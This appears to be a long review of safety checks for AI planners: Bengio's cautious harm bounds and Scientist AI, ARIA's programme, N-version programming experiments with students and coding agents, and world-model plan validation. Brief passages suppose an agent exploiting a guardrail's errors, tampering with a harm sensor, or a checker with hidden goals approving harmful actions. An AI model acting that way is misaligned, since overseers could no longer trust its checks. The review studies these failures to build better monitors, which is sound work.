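Bengio and colleagues point out that averaging the candidate theories' estimates of the probability of harm, weighted by plausibility, can understate the risk. If one unknown theory is correct and it alone predicts harm, the other theories can pull the average down. Taking the highest estimate avoids this, because it can never be lower than the correct theory's. But a large enough set of theories will include one that predicts harm from every action, so the paper gives two rules for deciding which theories to count.

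The first rule multiplies each theory's weight by its predicted probability of harm, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm estimate. With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, so its harm estimate must be at least as high. The theorem requires independent observations from a fixed source, a condition that agents usually break because their actions change what they observe. The theorem also doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

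The second rule does without independent observations. It ranks the theories by weight and drops any theory whose weight is less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the running total down to and including it. The harm estimate is the highest one among the theories that remain, a set written $I^\alpha$. If $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the following holds at every moment and for every action:

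$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

This is because data rarely provide strong evidence against the theory that produced them. The chance that the true theory's posterior weight ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight is at most $\delta$.

### An example with two theories

Suppose a guardrail for the warehouse robot has two theories, that the floor is dry (prior weight 99%) and that it is wet (1%). The robot plans to push the box at 1 m/s. The probability that the box goes over the edge is 0.1% on a dry floor and 95% on a wet one. The guardrail rejects any push whose estimated risk exceeds 5%.

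The robot can first make a test push at 0.5 m/s, which is safe under both theories. A slide of less than 5 cm, which counts as short, happens 90% of the time on a dry floor and 2% of the time on a wet one. For a guarantee that holds with 95% probability even when the floor is wet, $\alpha$ must be below $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$, so this example uses 0.0004.

| | Before the test push | After a short slide | After a long slide |
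|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the wet-floor theory | 1% | 0.02% | 9% |
| Average risk of the 1 m/s push | 1% | 0.12% | 8.6% |
| Cautious estimate of the risk | 95% | 0.1% | 95% |

Before the test, a guardrail that uses the average approves the push, and the box is lost on nearly every wet morning. The cautious rule rejects the push every morning, wet or dry. After a short slide, the weight of the wet-floor theory is less than $\alpha$, so the cautious rule drops the theory and approves the push. That is a mistake on the 2% of wet mornings when the test slide is short, which is within the theorem's 5% limit. The first rule, which uses the products, gives the same cautious estimates in all three columns.

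The method can also keep theories that the data could never distinguish. Suppose a sensor at the dock edge records fallen boxes. One theory defines harm as a box falling, another as the sensor recording a fall. As long as the sensor works, both theories fit every observation equally well, so both stay in the set if $\alpha$ is small enough. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent could then avoid even its first act of tampering with the sensor, if tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

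### When every candidate omits the danger

The example works because one of the candidates is a wet floor. Suppose all three were dry floors, with friction coefficients of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. They predict slides of 13, 10 and 8 cm for the 1 m/s push. The limit is 20 cm, so the push passes even under the largest prediction. Taking the maximum protects against a danger that most of the theories miss, provided at least one of them predicts it.

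Evidence does not necessarily fix this. If the test push produces a 13 cm slide on the wet floor, where the three theories predicted 2 or 3 cm, Bayes' rule shifts weight to the least wrong theory, the one with a coefficient of 0.4. The weights still add up to 100%, so they don't reveal that all three theories predicted badly. A guardrail needs a separate test to detect when even the best theory gave a tiny probability to what happened. This is one use for the monitoring that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend.

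Bengio and colleagues give a simple example of what can go wrong. A coin is fair, but the only two theories are that it lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time (the paper allows any such symmetrical pair). Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 7/3. After 400 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails usually differ by ten or more, which puts the odds above 4,000 to 1 in favour of a false theory. With more tosses, the weights keep swinging from near certainty in one theory to near certainty in the other. In other cases the weights do settle, on whichever theories best match the data overall. A theory can do well by that measure if it correctly predicts 99 dry mornings, even if it gets the one wet morning wrong.

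A longer list of candidate theories is more likely to include the correct one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a much larger version of this approach, called Scientist AI, in which a neural network generates the theories. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) still require a correct model among the candidates, but they argue that there will be one because the candidates include anything people can express in natural language, mathematics or computer code.

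This makes the premise more plausible, but it has drawbacks. The design favours short theories, and each additional bit of description roughly halves a theory's prior weight. If the correct theory is 20 bits longer than its simplest rival, it starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight, and $\alpha$ has to shrink accordingly. No computer can go through all the candidates, either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and acknowledges that nothing guarantees finding them all. Its partial remedy is to include every theory that human scientists have already proposed. Those theories would cover the physics of wet floors, but somebody or something would still have to detect that a particular floor was wet.

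### What the caution costs

Bengio and colleagues tested their 2024 rules in a simulated game. An agent chooses up to 25 times among ten options with different rewards, and a reward above a fixed limit sets off an explosion that ends the game. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determine the average rewards, so there are 1,024 candidate theories. The true theory is always among them, and all start with equal weight.

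Over 10,000 games per setting, the guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the guardrail allowed nearly every action and the agent died often. At values in between, the second rule did about as well as the plain average, sometimes with lower rewards and more deaths. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only if $\alpha$ is below 0.00005, and it gives no guarantee if $\alpha$ is above about 0.001.

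At larger values of $\alpha$, the harm estimates were still high enough more often than the theorem requires, but mostly because the rule overestimated the risk of fairly harmless actions. For actions that actually had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimates were usually too low. A developer who looked only at how often the bound held would not see that the guardrail failed mainly on dangerous actions.

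Even a guardrail that used the true theory had a high death rate when it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time. The limit on each action therefore has to account for the risk over the whole series.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest letting a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. Another open problem is that a neural network would have to estimate the weights and the risks, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. The theorem covers the exact calculation, not these estimates, so it offers no protection against a plan that exploits those errors.

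### Scientist AI as a check on another agent

Scientist AI is meant to predict and explain without pursuing goals. To judge another AI's proposed action, it generates plausible interpretations of the safety rule, estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. This addresses ambiguity in the rule, which a second world model alone does not. For example, if the rule is "do not endanger people" and one plausible interpretation includes blocking a fire exit, the check can reject a plan to leave the box in front of the fire door, though it still has to predict where the box will stop.

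The lack of goals matters because a checker with goals of its own might approve a harmful action deliberately. The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns this danger. It considers all the predictors that training could produce and groups them by how well they fit the training objective. If at most a fraction $R$ of any group is dangerous, and training increases that fraction by at most a factor $C$, then

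$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, for instance, the limit would be one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which a predictor is unlikely to give by accident. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Neither quantity has been measured.

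The paper's theorem does not cover honest mistakes. It defines safety according to the ideal Bayesian predictions from the available data, and the paper treats whether those predictions recognise the relevant hazards as a separate question. A Scientist AI that knew only about dry floors could be honest and still approve the fatal push. Removing hidden goals takes away one reason for an agent and its checker to fail together, but both could still fail because of gaps in the data they share.

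Adding another copy does little to close those gaps. The 2025 proposal suggests that a second instance of Scientist AI could guard the first, for redundancy. Since identical queries produce identical results, the second instance helps only if it answers a different question, such as whether publishing the first one's answer would cause harm.

### Objections, and what the programmes have built

Critics of guaranteed safety doubt that anyone can write the world model it needs. There is no complete set of rules for physics, chemistry and biology from which a computer could prove what a new molecule does in a human body, and the proof would also need precise data about that body. According to the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the biology that some proposals need is a thousand years of progress away, and building only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

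Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this. They accept that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. They reply that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

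They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That may be right, but the agent might have such a model when the people building the checker don't. The argument also has little bearing on accidents, where the agent causes harm because its model is wrong.

Some tasks don't need a world model. A DNA synthesiser can refuse every sequence on a fixed list without a model of disease, though it would need one to judge new sequences. Supporters of formal methods concede many of the practical limits and expect better mathematical AI to make proofs much easier to produce, which would help with the verifier more than with the world model.

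*Safeguarded AI*, the largest programme in this field, has moved towards easier tasks. The £59 million programme, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to build a common language and platform for formal world models, specifications and proof certificates. A separate part was to fund a team to develop the necessary machine learning. ARIA stopped the selection for that part shortly before applications closed, because it expected leading AI models to acquire many of the abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). It then expanded the work on the platform, and in 2026 it announced a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Success there would be valuable, but engineers can specify a program or a chip far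 more completely than a warehouse or a human body, so it would not test the hardest premise, that such physical systems can be specified well enough.

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit whose scientific work Bengio leads, is developing Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the formal argument and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components at scale.

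According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the team's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. The 2025 proposal is to adapt existing language models for this job first, and later replace them with a system trained from scratch. A guardrail adapted from an existing language model may have been trained on much of the same text as the agent it judges.

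## Experiments with independently written programs

How often separately built models fail together depends on how much harder some cases are than others, and only an experiment can show that. Ordinary programs suit such an experiment well because a researcher can give many people the same specification, run their programs on a million inputs and compare every answer with the right one.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

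Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for an imaginary missile-defence system. The program receives up to 100 radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. To decide this, it checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It outputs 241 yes-or-no values in all.

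The specification had been used in an earlier experiment, which had exposed many of its ambiguities. The students received fifteen worked examples and could consult any reference book, but not each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set would have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program, which had gone through several million tests of its own. A difference in any of the 241 values counted as a failure. They estimated that a real system would take about twenty years to receive a million such inputs.

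Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. The programs failed an average of about 700 times per million tests. One program failed 9,656 times, which was half of all the failures.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same input by chance. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, that probability is

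$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i} (1-p_j)$$

The two subtracted terms are the chance that no program fails and the chance that exactly one does. For a million inputs this gives about 127 coincident failures, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post that reanalyses the data. The actual number was 1,255. The test statistic is the gap between the actual number $K$ and the expected one, measured in standard deviations:

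$$z = \frac{K - nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}} = 100.51$$

A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

This count includes each such input once, whether two programs failed on it or eight, as happened on two inputs. Counting pairs of programs gives a stronger result. A randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, roughly 36 times as often as it would have if the programs failed independently.

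Pairs of programs varied widely in how often they failed together. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 of those. Program 20 was right 99.9% of the time, but it could have caught program 8's errors only where the two programs gave different wrong answers. Program 24, also from Irvine, failed on 260 inputs, but never on one where a Virginia program also failed.

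### Why different programmers failed on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For instance, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent with unlimited precision, but the cosine barely changes near 0 and 180 degrees (the cosine of 1 degree is 0.99985), so two different angles can have the same cosine after rounding.

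Another common mistake concerned three points on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two lie either in the same direction, at an angle of 0 degrees, or in opposite directions, at 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second possibility. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that some programs failed together because of the same mistake and others because of apparently different mistakes. They concluded that some inputs cause difficulty in several parts of a solution at once. For example, three points that lie almost on a line could cause errors in both an angle calculation and a circle calculation. Comparing two programs' code, or two models' architectures, would not reveal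 this kind of connection.

Bishop describes a later NASA experiment in which twenty teams wrote software to calculate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of them faulty. Two programs had different mistakes in the part that selects which sensors to use. A mistake there makes a program use too many sensors or too few, so both programs tended to go wrong at the moment a sensor failed.

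Some of the dependence in the missile experiment may come from error masking. Many of the conditions are true if any group of points has a certain property, so a program can be wrong about one group and still get the right result because of another. Bishop estimates that this could make coincident failures ten to a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the programs failed independently. The measured factor of 36 is within that range, so another task might have produced a much lower factor.

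Brilliant and colleagues doubted that small changes in how the students worked would have helped much. Supporters of N-version programming thought otherwise.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's inventors, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom version of it. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer each one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

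The critics said that the programmers were inexperienced and followed no common standards. Knight and Leveson replied that they had used the procedure the critics had published, and that their programs failed far less often than those in the critics' own experiments. One comparable experiment had an average failure rate of 27%, compared with 0.07% for theirs, although they conceded that its test inputs may have been unusually hard. One participant had more than ten years of professional experience, but the failures of that participant's program still correlated with those of a program written by a student who had none.

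The critics also considered 200 acceptance tests far too few. Knight and Leveson had kept the number low on purpose because they wanted to study the faults that remained. They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. A plausible reason is that someone who overlooks a special case when writing a program will also overlook it when choosing the tests.

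Avizienis and colleagues reported a different result from their own six-program experiment, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. But faults need not be identical to cause coincident failures. Their 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. Their published papers contained no test of independence. The NASA experiment, which one of the critics, John Kelly, worked on, did include such a test, and the test rejected independence too.

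Critics also objected that a vote gives a wrong output only if a majority of the programs make the same error. If three programs give three different answers, the system detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. This is true for an aircraft in flight, but a warehouse robot can usually stop and wait, so the difference between a wrong answer and no answer matters there.

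Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for this one problem, and that reliability estimates assuming independence may therefore be too optimistic. They did not say that N-version programming was useless, and their data show a considerable benefit.

### Mistakes that start in the specification

Every team in such an experiment works from the same specification, so the specification is an obvious possible cause of faults that their programs share. Knight and Leveson thought it caused none of the common faults in their experiment, but it was the main source of common faults in several others.

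Bishop gives figures for three programs written to shut down a nuclear reactor. At first, 12 of 104 known faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults were left, 10 of them from the specification. The teams and the testers had mostly found the coding mistakes. A misreading of the specification is harder to find, because the program will pass a test based on the same misreading.

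In another reactor experiment, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs that were then run side by side. All the faults found this way came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements, and none from coding or design. However, five of these faults appeared in only one program and two appeared in two programs, because the teams had filled the gaps differently. A vague requirement can therefore produce different errors in different programs, unlike a clear but wrong one, which will mislead everyone who follows it.

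Some researchers have given the teams different specifications. Bishop considers the benefit uncertain because the specifications may not describe the same system, and he reports better results from writing a single specification in a more formal notation. He worries more broadly that extra programs can bring "high conformity to the wrong specification". In that case, he would rather add a protective system that works on a different principle.

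### Experiments that found a larger benefit

In 2002, 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote programs for the same aircraft sensor problem that NASA had used in 1985. They worked from a corrected specification, and their programs had to pass about 1,200 acceptance tests. Cai, Lyu and Vouk then ran the programs on 100,000 random inputs (*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, 2005). Thirty of the 34 never failed. The other four failed 4,731 times in total, and two programs failed together on only 57 inputs. All 57 involved one badly written program, in which the students had typed in some results by hand.

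The total number of coincident failures is consistent with the programs failing independently, which would give about 63 when their failure rates are multiplied, but the counts for individual pairs are not. One pair failed together 25 times when 8 were expected, and another pair never failed together when 17 were expected. Four faulty programs are also too few to support a general conclusion.

Cai and colleagues estimated that a three-program vote has about 15,000 times fewer failures than a single program. This estimate is too high because they divided the 57 coincident failures by the number of possible triples without accounting for each pair belonging to 32 triples. The corrected figure is about 456, still by far the largest gain in any of these experiments.

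They credit the stable specification, better training and a more disciplined procedure. Even so, some of the mistakes were the same as in 1985. The software has to cut each sensor reading down to 12 bits. Eleven of NASA's twenty teams left this step out, and so did four of the Hong Kong teams, working 17 years later in another programming language. The most common mistakes were in the display, the easiest part of the program, probably because nobody paid much attention to it. These still count as difficult cases in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, because many teams got them wrong.

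Voting can make a system much more reliable even when the programs' failures are far from independent. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argues that three ordinary programs are more reliable than one excellent program, and cheaper in the long run where failures are costly. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculate that in the Knight–Leveson data the average set of three voting programs fails 19 times less often than the average single program. If the failures had been independent, it would have failed more than 600 times less often.

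Hatton expected this gain to grow as programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst programs one after another. In the Knight–Leveson data, the gain first fell, reaching 7 after four programs were removed, and then mostly rose. In the NASA data, the gain shrank as programs became more reliable. Voting cut failures by a factor of 64 in one of the operating conditions where single programs were least reliable, but only by a factor of two where they were most reliable. They concluded that nobody can tell in advance whether the gain will grow or shrink as the programs in a particular project improve.

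*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) describes how the computer scientist Lui Sha compared spending a fixed budget on one program with splitting it between three. The single program was almost always more reliable. Sha and Hatton disagree mainly about how much reliability extra effort can add to a single program, which the experiments do not measure.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

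Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software, have made it very cheap to produce additional versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to five agent systems running 23 language models. Each model tried to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed a 200-case acceptance test.

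On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, a much better record than the students'. But the programs' failures were again far from independent. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected under independence ($z = 29.20$). Using different languages or different agent systems did not stop programs from failing on the same inputs.

Most of the coincident failures come from using the wrong circle. Two of the fifteen conditions, numbers 9 and 14, depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Checking this requires finding the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same for a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, but the circumcircle of a flat triangle can be much larger.

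The points (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) all lie within a circle of radius 2 around the origin, but their circumcircle has a radius of 4.25. If the limit is 3, the points fit, but a program that mistakenly uses the circumcircle answers that they don't. It still passes nearly every test, because a flat triangle affects the result only if its size is near the limit and no other group of points determines the answer.

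Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. That fits two other conditions, whose wording leaves open how to measure an angle. It does not fit the circle mistake, which they themselves class as an implementation error in their analysis of the code. More likely, the models had all learned the formula for the circumcircle and used it where it did not apply. The specification was not wrong, though a clearer one might have prevented the mistake.

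Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and had each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the groups never failed. The researchers take this as strong evidence that voting among agent-written programs is useful.

Most of this gain comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the mean for single programs would be about 173. The mean for triples can also be worked out, because the published counts fit a simple pattern. Eighteen of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, two others fail together on ten more, and there are no other coincident failures. This pattern reproduces the 429 coincident failures, the number of triples that ever fail and the mean of 130.99. Leaving out the worst program gives a mean of about 123 for triples,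 so voting would have cut failures by less than a third. The students' programs still showed an 11-fold gain without their worst program.

A vote of three programs does little about the circle mistake. On the 419 inputs, 38% of single programs fail, and so do 31% of triples, since a triple fails if at least two of its members do. A vote of all 48 programs would never have failed, because only 21 of them ever did. Another option would have been to choose a good program instead of adding more, as all 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex ran on the million inputs without a failure.

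Ron and colleagues used a single specification, which may not be typical, and ran each combination of model and language only once. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira, 2026) covers 224 problems, twelve models and five languages. Programs from the same model were very similar. Those from different models differed more but still failed on the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Even different patterns of failure often had a common root cause.

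Adding more programs to a vote doesn't help when most of them share a mistake. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles* (2025) combined ten language models on programming tasks and found that choosing the most common answer led to a "popularity trap", in which widespread errors beat correct but unusual solutions. Voting made poor use of the models' different abilities, since a selector that always recognised the correct solution would have solved up to 83% more tasks than the best single model.

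### From voting programs to vetoing plans

A checking model vetoes plans instead of voting on them. Safety engineers have used pairs of programs this way for decades. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever two programs gave different results.

With this arrangement, an error gets through only if both programs are wrong. The experiments' counts allow a comparison with voting, measured in average failures per million inputs.

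| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 | Coding agents without the worst program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program is wrong | 700 | 387 | 173 |
| At least two of three are wrong | 37 | 131 | 123 |
| Both programs of a pair are wrong | 13 | 57 | 53 |
| Share of one program's failures that a second repeats | 2% | 15% | 30% |

Two programs, one of which can veto the other, let fewer errors through than three programs that vote. However, the pair also stops when only the checking program is wrong. In the 2026 experiment, that would happen about 330 times in a million, which most operators would accept. World models make far more errors than these programs, so their false alarms would be a much bigger problem.

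The last row is the most relevant to a checker. Excluding the worst programs, a typical agent-written program fails on fewer than two inputs in 10,000, but it fails on 30% of the inputs where another program has failed. The students' programs repeated each other's failures much less often. The agents' models may be more alike because they learned from overlapping code and text, but one experiment of each kind is not enough to confirm this.

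A veto works particularly well when the planner's model and the checking model err in opposite directions. In the reactor experiment with teams from three countries, Bishop found pairs of faults that never made two programs fail on the same input, because one fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other a wrong 0. A checking model that errs only towards caution would never approve an unsafe plan by mistake, though it would raise more false alarms.

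Disagreements are also worth investigating, whichever side has the majority. When engineers in a follow-up to the same experiment examined every difference between three programs, they found 31 of 33 known faults. In a study of the missile programs, majority voting exposed 18 of 27. The two studies used different programs, but voting does hide a fault whenever the correct program is outvoted.

Other features of the experiments do not carry over to world models. The missile specification defines the right answer for every possible input, and a trusted program can compute it. A warehouse floor has no such specification or program. A learned model has only recordings, which take the place of both the specification and the worked examples. If the recordings include no wet floors, reading them carefully will not reveal the omission. To count coincident failures, a developer also has to carry out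 the plans or rely on a simulator, which may itself omit some conditions.

Comparing the outputs of two world models is also harder than comparing two sets of 241 yes-or-no values, because the models will never predict exactly the same path. Somebody has to decide how large a difference should stop the robot. The designers of the Airbus A310's flap controls faced the same problem, and had the system disconnect when the outputs of its two programs differed by more than a set amount for a set time.

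Finally, the inputs were random. Few random sets of points contain a flat triangle that decides the result, so the circle mistake caused 419 failures in a million. When it causes a failure, the circle is always too large. A planner that benefited from overestimating the circle would look for flat triangles, and a checker with the same mistake would agree with it every time.

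## Experiments in which the planner's own model judges the plan

The planner's own model is the easiest one to obtain for checking a plan. Checking with it can't reveal a danger that the model omits, but it might catch mistakes in the search or show that a plan is unusual. Researchers have tested such checks with hand-written descriptions of the world and, more recently, with learned world models.

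### Validators that share the planner's description

Classical planners work from a hand-written description of the world, called a domain. For each action, the domain lists the conditions that must hold beforehand and the action's effects. For example, pushing a box to a mark might require the robot to stand next to the box, and the effect would be that the box is at the mark. A validator goes through a finished plan, checking that each action's conditions hold before applying its effects, and then checks that the final state meets the goal.

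Checking a plan against the planner's own model is a good way to catch bugs in the planning software. VAL, a widely used validator, was essential at a competition where the entrants' planners produced more than 5,000 plans. But a validator decides whether a plan is valid "with respect to the domain model", as Howey, Long and Fox write in *Validating plans with exogenous events*. If the model omits the condition that the floor must be dry, the validator approves a push on a wet floor. Most errors are in the domain models, while the planning engine stays largely the same from one application to the next, according to Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*.

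At the workshop that Fox and colleagues organised, engineers from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory described the planner on the EO-1 satellite. A second program turned its plans into commands and checked them first. To keep the two programs consistent, the engineers generated some of these checks from the planner's model. In their printed example, the text says that an instrument's cover must be open during calibration, but the planner's model requires the status "closed", and so does the generated check. This may be a misprint or an odd naming convention, but a real error would have passed from the model into the check in the same way.

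The engineers also built a safety monitor without knowledge of the planner's model. It checked the actual commands only for violations of the safety and operating rules. It could therefore catch errors in the planner's model, but its rules came from the same safety review as that model, so it would also miss anything the reviewers had overlooked.

The distinction matters more now that language models can write the domains. In *SPAR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote domains for 30 kinds of drone task. With the best method, a planner found plans for 95% of the problems. That showed only that the domains allowed a solution, so the researchers used VAL to run the plans against separate, correct domains. Plans from the correct domains ran in the generated ones more often than the reverse, which suggests that the generated domains tended to leave out conditions. *SCOPE* (2026)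 similarly uses simulator failures to find errors in a domain after its validator has accepted the plan.

### How a longer search can make a plan worse

A learned world model has undocumented errors, and a planner's search can find them. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, compare this to a known weakness of image classifiers. If a computer keeps adjusting a picture until a classifier is confident that it shows a cat, the result may be a mosaic of coloured blocks. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. Similarly, an ordinary search can produce, without any attacker, an adversarial plan, which fails although the planner's own model predicts success.

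Their main experiment uses DINO-WM, a published world model, on a simulated task called Wall, in which an agent has to reach a goal in a space divided by a wall with one door. The model predicts one latent state for each block of five actions, and a plan consists of five blocks. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

1. The planner starts with a normal distribution for every action and draws 300 plans.
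2. The world model predicts where each plan ends. The predicted cost is the distance between that latent state and the latent state of the goal.
3. The planner keeps the 30 plans with the lowest predicted cost.
4. It calculates the mean and spread of each action across those 30 plans, and draws the next 300 plans from a normal distribution with that mean and spread.
5. After 30 rounds, and 9,000 candidates, it returns the latest mean as its plan.

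Planners normally execute only the final plan. Tian and colleagues executed the mean plan after every round, always from the same starting point, to see what further search achieved. On 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds and then fell to 39% after 30. When the search ran for 60 rounds, the success rate fell to 28%. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, but the true cost, calculated from the image the simulator reached, started to rise after round 11.

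The cause is the third step. Some of the 30 plans that the planner keeps are good, but others only look good because the model underestimates their cost, as in the earlier example of a planner choosing among 100 plans. To measure this, the researchers executed 50 candidates from a single round. After 10 rounds, the true difference in cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the predicted difference. After 20 rounds it was only 44%, so by then the planner was selecting mostly for the model's errors.

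The planner produced 30 successive plans for each of the 148 problems. At least one plan worked for 122 problems, but the final plan failed on 64 of those. A perfect judge choosing among the 30 plans would have solved 82% of the problems, about twice as many as the planner did.

### Whether the model can recognise the failures

The planner's own model was almost useless for judging plans. Tian and colleagues took the problems that the planner had solved in at least one round and used scores to distinguish later plans that still worked from those that failed. They measured each score by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failed plan as worse than a randomly chosen successful one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

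The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube, and the planner uses another published model, LeWM. Measures of novelty did little better. One uses the distance between the predicted final state and the nearest state in the training data, on the theory that an unfamiliar state suggests a bad prediction. It scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of several similar measures scored 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

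These measures fail because the search has already selected plans whose predicted ending resembles the goal, and the goal is an ordinary image. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted ending that was as close to the training data as a real image is.

The planned actions are slightly more informative. On Wall, many adversarial plans contain unusually large movements, and two scores based on the size of the actions reached 0.61 and 0.63. On Cube, only 3% of the actions fall outside the range of the training data, and these scores reached at most 0.56. The individual actions there are normal, but the model mispredicts the effect of combining them.

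### The fault behind the Wall results

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half the change in position that an action causes. The adversarial plans exploit this error with movements that are too large. Prediction error on held-out recordings, the usual test of a world model, did not reveal the problem, presumably because those recordings contain the same fault.

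The next table compares remedies, all without replanning.

| Remedy on Wall | What it adds | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 39% |
| 60 rounds instead of 30 | More search | 28% |
| 900 candidates per round instead of 300 | More search | 45% |
| Keeping actions within the training range | The range of recorded actions | 52% |
| Stopping early | Results of plans executed on other problems | 56% |
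| Penalty on disagreement among five predictors | Four retrained predictors | 61% |
| Reading single actions back from the prediction | A small extra network | 64% |
| Round-trip check | A small extra network | 76% |
| Correcting the position labels | Correct data | 82% |

More search did not significantly improve the results. Penalizing disagreement among the five predictors (four retrained and one released) helped noticeably, but all five probably learned the wrong rate. If so, they would agree on it, and the penalty would not correct the error. The next section covers other evidence on such ensembles.

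Correcting the labels removes the known cause. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on positions corrected with the simulator, success rose to 82% without any check. It reached 85% when they read the positions from the images instead. The same fine-tuning on the original labels reached only 42% on a smaller set of 50 problems, so further training alone did not explain the gain. The difference between the success rate with the round-trip check and the 82% could be chance. However, the check works even when nobody knows the labels are faulty.

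### How the round-trip check works

The round-trip check adds a small inverse network to the world model. This network estimates the action from two consecutive states. The world model predicts states from the planner's actions, and the inverse network then estimates the actions from those predicted states. If the estimated actions differ from the planner's, the prediction does not fit the plan.

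The inverse network estimates only the sum of the five actions in each block, because the individual actions can't be determined from the states before and after the block. For example, an agent that moves one unit to the right five times ends up in the same place as one that moves five units at once and then waits. On TwoRoom, another navigation task, the network explained 96% of the variation in the sums, while a network trained to recover single actions did no better than guessing their average.

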